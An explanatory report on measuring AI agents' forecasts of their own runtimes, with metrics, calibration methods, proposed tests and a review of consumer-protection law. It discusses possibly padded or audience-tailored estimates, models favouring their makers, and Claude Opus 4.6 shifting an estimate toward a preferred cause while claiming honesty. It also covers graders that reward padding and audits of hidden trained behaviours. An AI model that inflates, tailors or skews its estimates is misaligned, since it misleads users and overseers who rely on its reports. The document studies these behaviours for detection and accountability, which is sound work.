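Let F be the forecast for a task and T its median runtime. Three measures summarise the errors, using natural logarithms (ln) and averaging over all tasks:

- Bias factor = exp(average of ln(F/T))
- Typical miss = exp(average of |ln(F/T)|)
- Slope = b in the line ln F = a + b ln T that best fits the data by least squares

Logarithms give equal weight to a forecast that is twice the runtime and one that is half of it. Here is an example with five tasks:

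| Forecast (minutes) | Runtime (minutes) | Forecast ÷ runtime | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 | 240 | 0.5 | 2 |

The five ratios multiply to 9, and the fifth root of 9 gives a bias factor of 1.55. The misses multiply to 36, and the fifth root of 36 gives a typical miss of 2.05. The slope is 0.53, so when one job takes ten times as long as another, its forecast is only about 3.4 times as long.

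The bias factor shows that the forecasts tend to be too long, but not that the longest job took twice its forecast. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias factor, so it could be 1 even if every forecast were badly wrong. The typical miss avoids this cancellation, but it is the same for a model that always forecasts double the actual time and one that always forecasts half.

The slope shows how the error changes with the length of the job. In this example, the fitted line matches the actual runtime at about an hour, so the model tends to overestimate shorter jobs and underestimate longer ones. But the slope doesn't depend on the overall level of the forecasts, so it would still be 0.53 if the model tripled all five.

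A developer can compare the model with a forecaster that always gives the same answer. Forecasting 20 minutes for all five jobs would give a bias factor of 0.85, which is closer to 1 than the model's, but the typical miss would be 2.7 and the slope 0. The model's estimates are more biased than this forecaster's but more informative about the tasks.

Five tasks are enough for an illustration, but a test needs far more. If a model's errors are about as scattered as Fable 5.1's, with a typical miss of 2.6, the margin of error on the bias factor is roughly a factor of 1.4 either way with 50 tasks and 1.2 with 200. A bias factor of 1.3 from 50 tasks could therefore easily be due to chance.

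Chance variation in runtime also flattens the slope. Suppose the typical runtimes of different tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, and individual runs vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.5. Forecasts that exactly matched every task's typical runtime would get a slope of only 0.9 if the team ran each task once, because 1.5² divided by (1.5² + 0.5²) is 0.9. Averaging the logarithms of four runs per task would raise the slope to 0.97. A slope slightly below 1 from single runs is poor evidence that a model underestimates the differences between tasks.

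### Asking for percentiles

A team can ask the model for two time estimates per task, a median and a 90th percentile, because they can't tell from a single estimate how sure the model is. The agent should finish within the median half the time and within the 90th percentile nine times out of ten. The team can then count how often it does. If the 90th percentiles are well calibrated, the agent should usually finish within them on 84 to 96 of 100 separate tasks.

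Counting alone is easy to game. A model could forecast a year for nine tasks and one second for the tenth, and it would beat exactly 90% of its forecasts. Pinball loss, a score for percentile forecasts, catches this by also measuring how far off each forecast was. For a percentile p, written as a fraction, a forecast q and a runtime t, the loss is:

- p × (t − q) if the job takes longer than the forecast
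- (1 − p) × (q − t) if it doesn't

For a 90th-percentile forecast, each minute a job runs past the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each minute it finishes early adds 0.1. Suppose ten runs of a job take 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 25, 30 and 60 minutes. The table shows the average loss for three forecasts, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Loss as a median | Loss as a 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
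| 17 minutes | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 40 minutes | 11 | 3.8 |
| 120 minutes | 49 | 9.8 |

Forty minutes is a poor estimate of the median but a good estimate of the 90th percentile. Two hours is a bad estimate of either, so a model can't improve its score just by padding its estimates. If the loss were calculated in minutes, the longest jobs in a mixed set of tasks would dominate the score. The team can avoid this by calculating the loss on the logarithms of the times, and the best estimate will still be the same percentile.

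Models' ranges tend to be too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked small commercial models for ranges around rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped, as GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90% and 64% when it was 99%.

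Ouyang and colleagues found the same problem with newer agents' forecasts of their own token use. The agents gave 5th and 95th percentiles before starting, so 90% of the actual token counts should have fallen between them, but only 52.7% did. If models are equally overconfident about time, a stated 90th percentile might be too short even when the median is too long.

A developer can correct the percentiles without retraining the model by using conformal prediction. To correct a 90th percentile with records from 19 past tasks, the developer divides each runtime by the 90th percentile the model gave for it and takes the 18th smallest result. If that is 1.8, the developer multiplies future 90th-percentile forecasts by 1.8, so 30 minutes becomes 54. At least 90% of new tasks should then finish within the corrected forecast, provided they resemble the old ones. A similar correction by Epstein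 and colleagues brought the 99% ranges to about the intended coverage. A developer would need to redo the correction whenever the model or its speed changed.

### When a long estimate is honest

The best single forecast depends on how bad it is for the job to finish late compared with early. Suppose each minute late is k times as bad for the user as each minute early. Adding a minute to the forecast adds a minute of earliness if the job would have finished within the forecast anyway, and removes a minute of lateness if it wouldn't. If p is the chance of finishing within the forecast, these effects balance when p = k(1 − p), so the best forecast is the k/(k + 1) quantile (a quantile is a percentile written as a fraction). If early and late are equally bad, that is the median. If lateness is nine times as bad, it is the 90th percentile.

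This can justify a lot of padding. A few runs often take much longer than the rest, so a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) is a reasonable model of runtimes. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1, about two thirds of runs fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median. A forecast of three times the median is then the 86th percentile, which is the best choice when k is about 6.4. Someone who needs the result for a meeting might well think being late is six times as bad as being early.

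The same user should get much less padding when the runtime is more predictable. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the longest of four runs, measured in tokens, typically used about twice as many as the shortest, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.34 on the logarithmic scale. If runtimes varied by that amount and the agent knew the median, a k of 6.4 would justify a forecast of only about 1.45 times the median. An honest threefold margin therefore requires either very unequal penalties for underestimating and overestimating or considerable uncertainty about the job.

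"How long will this take?" doesn't specify a percentile, so a bias factor of 3 could reflect reasonable caution about being late. That explanation doesn't apply if the question asks for a median, because honest median estimates of lognormal runtimes should give a bias factor close to 1. Developers should specify the quantile in the test and tell users which one they are seeing. An agent could also give two quantiles, for example "probably 10 minutes, but allow 30".

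### Estimates that nobody asked for

Complaints like the Replit customer's are mostly about timelines that agents volunteer, which don't appear in a test that asks for a forecast. A developer can find them in its own session logs, within the limits of its privacy rules. Outsiders can use public collections:

- *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, including users' prompts and agents' replies, from developers who chose to share them.
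- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines some of those sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with timestamps.
- *AgentLogs* (2026) is far larger, with 635,886 sessions, but nearly all of them come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

These samples aren't representative. *SWE-chat* reflects early adopters, and *AgentLogs* points out that *SWE-chat*'s collection method favours successful sessions. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the time estimates in any of these collections.

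A program could first search agents' messages for durations. Garikaparthi used simple rules to turn wording into numbers, such as taking the midpoint of "1–2 minutes" and counting "a few seconds" as three seconds. A person or another model would then have to label each result, because "this takes two minutes" might refer to one test rather than the whole job. The labels should include whose time the agent meant, if the agent specified, and whether the user had asked for an estimate.

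Converting units can introduce errors. "Two weeks" could mean 80 working hours or 336 clock hours, which differ by a factor of 4.2. The team should keep the original wording and show the results under both readings. It should measure runtime from when the user tells the agent to go ahead, and subtract any time the agent spent waiting for replies.

The hardest estimates to check are those for jobs that were never finished. If a user reads "three weeks" and gives up, the log contains a forecast but no runtime. Leaving these cases out could remove the forecasts that did the most harm. A developer could have an agent do a sample of the abandoned jobs in a test environment and time them. The developer should also count plans without a time estimate, because a model that gives an absurd timeline in one plan out of a thousand needs a different remedy from one that does so in every plan.

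### Making forecasts better

The simplest fix is to divide every forecast by the bias factor. In the five-task example, this brings the bias factor to 1, but the typical miss falls only from 2.05 to 1.88, and the slope stays at 0.53. Most of the error comes from misjudging individual tasks, which dividing every forecast by the same number can't correct. Any correction also needs testing on tasks that weren't used to calculate it.

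A clock helps an agent manage its time during a task. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time allowed, and in 32% when each message also included the time remaining. They were capable of making a deal, since they almost always reached one when the limit was a number of turns.

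Other time cues were less reliable. Repeating the original deadline didn't consistently help, and telling models to keep track of time themselves helped some and hurt others. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that the agents in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* kept misjudging when to refresh old information even with timestamps. None of these studies tested whether a clock improves forecasts made before a task starts.

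A model needs information about earlier jobs to forecast how long the next one will take. The harness could record each finished task and its runtime in a file, then show the model the most relevant entries before its next forecast. Unlike a fixed instruction such as "a week of human work takes you ten minutes", the file would reflect any increase in the model's speed as new runtimes were added. No published work seems to have measured how much such a file improves agents' forecasts on long jobs.

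Software outside the model can also make the forecast. *TAO* (2026), a system for scheduling agents' work on servers, estimates how long a tool will take from its past runs. With at least two runs on record, it uses

estimate = d + √(2s²L/n) + 3RL/n

where n is the number of past runs, d their average duration, s² their variance, R the difference between the longest and shortest, and L about 2.71. Suppose a set of tests has taken 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 and a range of 30. After 10 runs the estimate is about 92 seconds, and after 100 it is about 65. The formula pads more when it has less evidence, which is honest caution, but with more evidence the estimate approaches the average. A user who wants a time the job will almost certainly beat needs a high percentile of past durations instead.

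### Predicting tokens from past runs

The most detailed recent work on forecasting from past runs, by Ouyang and colleagues, predicts token use. They trained a predictor to estimate how many steps remain and how much the context will grow. Both matter because an agent rereads its context at every step, so opening a 10,000-token file with 20 steps to go adds about 200,000 tokens to the total. They used 11,712 recorded runs by six models and tested the predictor on tasks it hadn't seen.

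The table shows average errors for GPT-5.4 on real programming problems, where the median run used roughly 245,000 to 315,000 tokens, depending on the harness. The last column shows the errors in forecasts of the tokens still needed, which are updated as the agent works.

| Source of forecast | Error before starting | Error during the job |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
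| The agent itself | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| Trained predictor | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the work starts, the trained predictor is only slightly better than the agent here, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the agent did better. Across all the models and kinds of task, the predictor did worse than the best alternative in 15 of 24 comparisons before the start. Its advantage comes once it has information about how the job is going, so a developer might gain more from updating forecasts during the work than from perfecting the first one.

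The predictor was better at expressing uncertainty from the beginning. Its initial 90% ranges contained 82.0% of the results, compared with 52.7% for the agents' ranges, though the predictor's ranges were about twice as wide. Ouyang and colleagues had used past tasks to correct the predictor's ranges but not the agents', so the same correction might give the agents some of this improvement.

Training the model is less dependable. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on examples with narrow ranges, its ranges contained the true token count 26% of the time. Training on examples with wide ranges raised that to over 90%, but the midpoint was then typically off by 170%. Training with rewards alone failed because the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

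A developer can turn a token forecast into minutes by dividing the number of tokens the model will write by its writing speed, then adding the time its tools will take. For example, Fable 5.1 wrote about 80 tokens per second in the October experiments. If a job required it to write 60,000 tokens and run three minutes of tests, the forecast would be 15.5 minutes. Ouyang and colleagues predicted input and output tokens together, so a developer would first need to change their predictor to forecast output tokens separately. No published work seems to have tested this method on whole jobs.

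Records from one model don't transfer perfectly to another. When Ouyang and colleagues applied their method to a model it hadn't been trained on, its error in predicting the cost of single steps was 1.02 times the error from using the new model's past median as the prediction. With 20 tasks from the new model, the ratio fell to 0.95. A developer will therefore probably need to collect new runs after each release and recheck the forecasts before showing them to users.

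## What tests would tell deliberate tuning from honest error?

A forecast of 30 minutes for a ten-minute job looks the same whether the model's maker wanted long forecasts, a grader happened to reward them, or the model can't accurately estimate its own speed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the forecast changes too.

| Explanation | Does the bias survive when the model sees its past runtimes? | Does it depend on who is asking? | Does it grow during reward training? | Does it appear in models with no product to sell? |
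|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate tuning | Probably | Possibly, in whatever way helps sales | Yes, unless it comes from the system prompt | No, unless they learned it from a commercial model |
| Accidental reward | Probably | Only if graders' tastes did | Yes | Only if their graders had similar tastes |
| Ignorance of speed | Mostly not | No | Forecasts stay the same, but the bias factor rises if the model gets faster | Yes |
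| Cautious padding | It shrinks to a margin that fits the spread of runtimes | Yes, longest where lateness does most harm | Only if graders punish lateness | Yes |

The top two rows are nearly the same because training can produce identical models whether a company chooses a reward to lengthen forecasts or chooses the same reward for an unrelated purpose. Tests on a model can make deliberate tuning seem more or less likely, but proof of intent has to come from people or documents.

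### Show the model its own records

Researchers could ask a model to forecast how long a job will take, then ask again in a new session that includes a list of earlier jobs and how long the same model took on each. Suppose it first forecasts 30 minutes, but similar jobs took between 8 and 13 minutes, with a median of 10. If the model only lacked this information, it should now forecast about 10 minutes, or perhaps 13 if it is cautious. If it still forecasts 30, that would suggest tuning or reward is the cause.

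But the model might just be bad at learning from records. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models experience of succeeding and failing at tasks, and many remained overconfident, though Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were exceptions. To check for this problem, researchers can give the model the same list labelled as another agent's and ask how long the next job will take that agent. If the model estimates 10 minutes for the other agent and 30 for itself, it can clearly learn from the list.

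A forecast that drops to 10 minutes is also ambiguous, because agents tend to copy any duration they see, as they did in AI Village. A model tuned to inflate its estimates might copy the listed durations as readily as one making an honest error. Adding clearly labelled records from a much slower machine would show whether the model picks out the relevant ones.

The nearest published test is Garikaparthi's small experiment, in which GPT-5's overestimates shrank after feedback on one of its errors. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave to future work the related question of whether agents forecast better when they have information about how fast they generate text.

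### Change who is asking

A test could present the same job with one of three introductions. In the first, the user is comparing agents before paying for any of them. In the second, the user already subscribes and wants the work started now. In the third, an engineer has to reserve a test server for the job. A request for a median forecast follows each introduction.

One test is to have a shopper, a subscriber and an engineer each ask the model how long the same task will take. A model that simply can't predict its own speed should give all three the same answer. A cautious model might give the engineer the longest forecast, since an overrun would upset a schedule. A company that tuned its model's forecasts to each type of user would want short ones for the shopper, who might otherwise leave, and long ones for the subscriber, who will see the work finish early. But simpler tuning would lengthen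 everyone's forecast equally, so equal answers don't rule out deliberate tuning.

The introductions can also mislead researchers by changing how big the job sounds. A shopper's job may sound like a small trial and an engineer's like part of a huge system, so the task description has to state the job's size. The model may also be telling people what they want to hear. Researchers could test for that by adding a fourth user, such as an employee who wants a long estimate to show a manager. If the model predicts a longer time for this user, flattery explains the differences better than salesmanship does.

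Rewording a question moved forecasts by about 10% in the August study, so differences smaller than that mean little. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, about 120 forecasts per introduction would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. *Your agents are not time aware* reports that Sol's forecasts varied 2.5 times as much as Fable's between repetitions, so Sol would need more. Forecasts are easy to collect because nobody has to run the jobs.

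*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two similar experiments on shopping. One varied whom a shopping agent was working for, and the other set users' interests against advertisers'. Neither seems to have covered time estimates.

### Ask about a rival's model

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour the companies that made them. In a preregistered study, they used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company than to others. They found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

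The same design would work for time. Suppose Claude forecasts 30 minutes for Claude Code and 20 for Codex, while GPT forecasts 24 and 16. Claude's forecasts are longer for both products, but each model's forecast for Claude Code is 1.5 times its forecast for Codex, so neither model forecasts differently for its own product. If Claude had instead forecast 60 minutes for Claude Code, its ratio would be 3, twice GPT's.

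An unusually long forecast for the model's own product would fit underpromising, and an unusually short one would fit ordinary favouritism. In the August study, which came close to this test, the models forecast slightly less time for themselves than for an unnamed "frontier AI agent".

Changing only a company's name can affect a model's forecasts. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues point out that a model that shows no bias may be good at keeping its preferences out of its answers, or may have no preference.

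Reputation is a likely confound. In one experiment, coding agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, even though the same model had written them all. A model might also expect a rival to be quick because people say it is. Researchers could reduce this by showing a model the same work log under different agents' names and asking how long the named agent's next job will take.

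Researchers should also tell the model in its system prompt that it is a different company's product. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured whichever name it had been given. If the model's forecasts also favour the name it is given, the model is favouring itself, whoever made it, and training to promote one company's product is a poor explanation.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that anyone planned the behavior. Finke and Casper found loyalty but leave open whether the companies intended it, caused it by accident, or had nothing to do with it directly.

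### Make a decision depend on the forecast

Researchers can offer an agent a choice to test whether it acts on its stated forecast. A quick patch earns 1 point. A full repair earns 2 points if the agent finishes within a time limit, and nothing if it finishes late.

If the agent thinks it will finish in time with probability p, the repair is worth 2p points on average. It should choose the repair when p is above one half, which happens when the time limit is longer than its median estimate of how long the repair will take. Researchers can repeat the choice with different limits to find where the agent switches, then compare that limit with the median the agent states in a separate session.

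If an agent estimates 30 minutes for a repair but still chooses it with a 12-minute limit, it is acting on a shorter estimate than the one it gave, so it is padding. That would be evidence against ignorance, but it wouldn't show whether the padding came from tuning, reward or caution. If the agent chooses the repair only when the limit is about 30 minutes or more, it probably has no better estimate, unless training has also distorted the estimate it acts on.

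The test works only if the points are set correctly. If the repair earned 3 points, a sensible agent would choose it even with only a one-in-three chance of finishing, and its honest time estimate would look padded. An agent may also choose the repair because it tends to choose small fixes. Including a job of known length, such as a script that always runs for ten minutes, would reveal that tendency.

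*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gives some reason to expect this to work, because the models it tested made roughly rational decisions given their stated chances of success. But stakes can also change the estimate itself. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and told them the answer would determine whether money went to a good or a bad cause. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the answer was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million, while insisting that the estimate was honest. The reward in a time experiment should therefore be something dull, like points, and researchers should give little weight to the model's own assurances of honesty.

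### Compare models that nobody is selling

If an open model from a research institute gives the same long forecasts as a commercial one, a sales strategy becomes a less likely explanation. Researchers should compare the forecasts in minutes, not only the bias factors, because slow hardware like OLMo3's lowers the bias factor even if the forecasts are the same.

Open models can also inherit habits from the commercial models that write or rate their training answers, so OLMo might give long forecasts because it learned to from an OpenAI model. A version that has only been pretrained is a cleaner comparison, but it may need several examples to answer in the right form, and the durations in those examples can influence its forecasts.

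These tests also need to be tested, and *AuditBench* (2026) offers a way to do that. It provides 56 models into which researchers deliberately trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. AI investigators then tried to identify the behaviours, and did best with tools that only query the model from outside. This is encouraging because outsiders usually have no other access.

For time estimates, researchers could train one copy of an open model to triple its forecasts, reward another for finishing early, teach a third to allow for delays, and leave a fourth unchanged. A team that didn't know which copy was which would then run the tests above. If the team couldn't tell the copies apart, its results for Claude or GPT would be weak evidence.

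### What only the developer can test

Developers keep versions of a model from different stages of training, called checkpoints. They can ask each one to forecast the same jobs, then time it doing them. Three patterns would be informative:

- Forecasts get longer while runtimes stay the same. Something in training is encouraging long forecasts.
- Forecasts stay the same while runtimes fall. The model has become faster without learning that it has.
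- Forecasts are already long after pretraining. Reward training didn't create the bias, though it may have preserved it.

The developer should also ask every checkpoint how long tasks unrelated to AI take, such as painting a room. If those estimates grow as well, the model is giving longer durations in general. A growing bias wouldn't show which reward caused it, so the developer would also have to repeat part of the training without the suspected reward.

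Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints this way in their study of graders' preferences. Their method of training copies of a model on opposite beliefs would also work for time estimates. Some copies would be trained on documents in which graders prefer early finishes, and others on documents in which graders want accurate forecasts. This method also keeps the test out of the prompt, where the model might notice it.

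An easier test is to have the reward model score answers that differ in only one detail. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* did this by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. A developer could take a project plan and change only the time estimate, from ten minutes to an hour to two weeks. If the reward model scores the two-week plan highest for a ten-minute job, training on that score could make an AI model's time estimates longer.

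That covers only a taste for long estimates. To test whether graders reward early finishes, the developer has to vary the runtime as well:

| | Job took 10 minutes | Job took 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forecast 10 minutes | On time | Late |
| Agent forecast 60 minutes | Early | On time |

The finished work is identical in all four cases. If the early case scores higher than the on-time case with a ten-minute runtime, the grader rewards padded estimates, and if it scores lower, the grader rewards accurate ones. Comparing only the late and early cases would be a mistake, because a grader that simply rewards fast work would produce the same gap.

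Changing the number in a time estimate is easy, but some estimates affect the rest of the plan. For example, a two-week schedule has phases that a ten-minute one lacks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had a model rewrite answers to add a feature such as vagueness, then rewrite them again to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites helps separate the effect of the feature from the effect of rewriting. None of these studies of reward models seems to have tested durations.

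The developer's files are the best place to look for intent. An investigator could search grading instructions for phrases such as "ahead of schedule" or "faster than expected", and check whether graders saw both the forecast and the runtime. If the developer tested two versions of its agent, the investigator could also check whether it recorded how satisfied users were when work finished early, and whether that affected which version it released.

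A message proposing longer estimates to make the product look fast, followed by a change that produced them, would be strong evidence of deliberate tuning. A satisfaction score tied to early finishes, with no sign that anyone had thought about the estimates, would be consistent with honest error. Companies have ordinary reasons to measure satisfaction with speed, so finding such a measure in internal records would prove little on its own. Finding no record of intent would also prove little, because people can agree on things without writing them down.

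### What disclosure would let an outsider check

A company doesn't have to publish its training data to make these questions answerable. For each model, it could release:

- every instruction about time in its system prompts, with dates
- the bias factor, typical miss and slope, with the tasks, harness, effort setting and speed behind them
- whether graders saw forecasts or runtimes, and any grading instructions that mention either
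- forecasts from several checkpoints on the same set of jobs
- any product experiment that changed time estimates, including what it measured and what the company decided

Outsiders could repeat the calibration measurements, but for the rest they would have to trust the company or rely on an auditor who had seen the originals. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, recommends independent review of training and evaluation, with written reasons for any choice that puts engagement ahead of users' interests. It adds that correcting a model's behaviour doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the same company makes the next decision. A company could correct one model's forecasts and still have the same reasons to inflate the next model's.

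A line in the terms of service saying that estimates may be inaccurate would be much less useful, because it would apply whether the model was ignorant or its estimates were deliberately padded.

### When consumer-protection law might apply

Advertised claims are the easiest for a regulator to act on. For example, anyone can time Anthropic's fast mode and compare the result with its advertised speed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them, and it has brought cases over claims about AI performance. In comments for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) lists DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado among the companies involved.

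Claims about time saved may be more open to challenge than claims about speed. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, has repeatedly objected to productivity claims based on users' perceptions instead of measurements, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Its decisions aren't law, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them. The threefold speedup that technical workers reported in METR's survey would therefore be risky to advertise, since METR's timed trials found much less.

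A forecast that a model gives in conversation is harder to fit into the rules. Under the FTC's test, a statement or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, which means it affects what they do. A ten-week estimate for building an app could qualify if it persuaded a customer to pay for fast mode. If the customer went ahead anyway and got the app in two hours, it would be hard to say what the estimate changed. The company could also argue that the estimate was for a human developer.

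In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that is more relevant to the suspicion about padding. Under the proposal, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, companies are likely to deceive if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users reasonably expect, without adequate disclosure. Secretly tuning a model to make its maker look fast would fit that description.

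Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that the proposal separates intentional steering from hallucinations, which come from the limits of the technology. If a model misstates its speed because it doesn't know it, that would presumably count as a hallucination. It is unclear how the proposal would classify a bias that training rewarded by accident, particularly if the company later found out and left it alone.

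The proposal is a weak basis for a case, though. It is mainly about ideology and state AI laws, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC doesn't seem to have adopted a final version.

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't. Authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims. A company can break the rules without intending to mislead. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the cable company UPC for giving a single customer wrong information, apparently by mistake. An AI company might therefore be liable for an honest error if a court treated the model's forecast as the company's own statement and found that it had affected a purchase.

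The directive protects consumers, but many buyers of coding agents are businesses. The FTC is less restricted, and DLA Piper (2026) sees a recent case as a sign that the agency will also act over AI claims that harm businesses.

It is also hard to assign responsibility when one company builds its agent on another's model. Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK's CMA sets AI consumer law guidance*, makes businesses responsible for what their AI does even if someone else supplied it. Under that guidance, a company like Replit couldn't avoid a complaint about a ten-week plan by blaming the model's maker.

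New EU rules may cover estimates that vary with the customer. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a planned law on manipulative design and unfair personalisation, which the Commission scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. An agent that quoted shoppers ten minutes and subscribers two hours for the same job would be an obvious candidate for these rules. No regulator seems to have brought a case over a model's estimate of its own working time.
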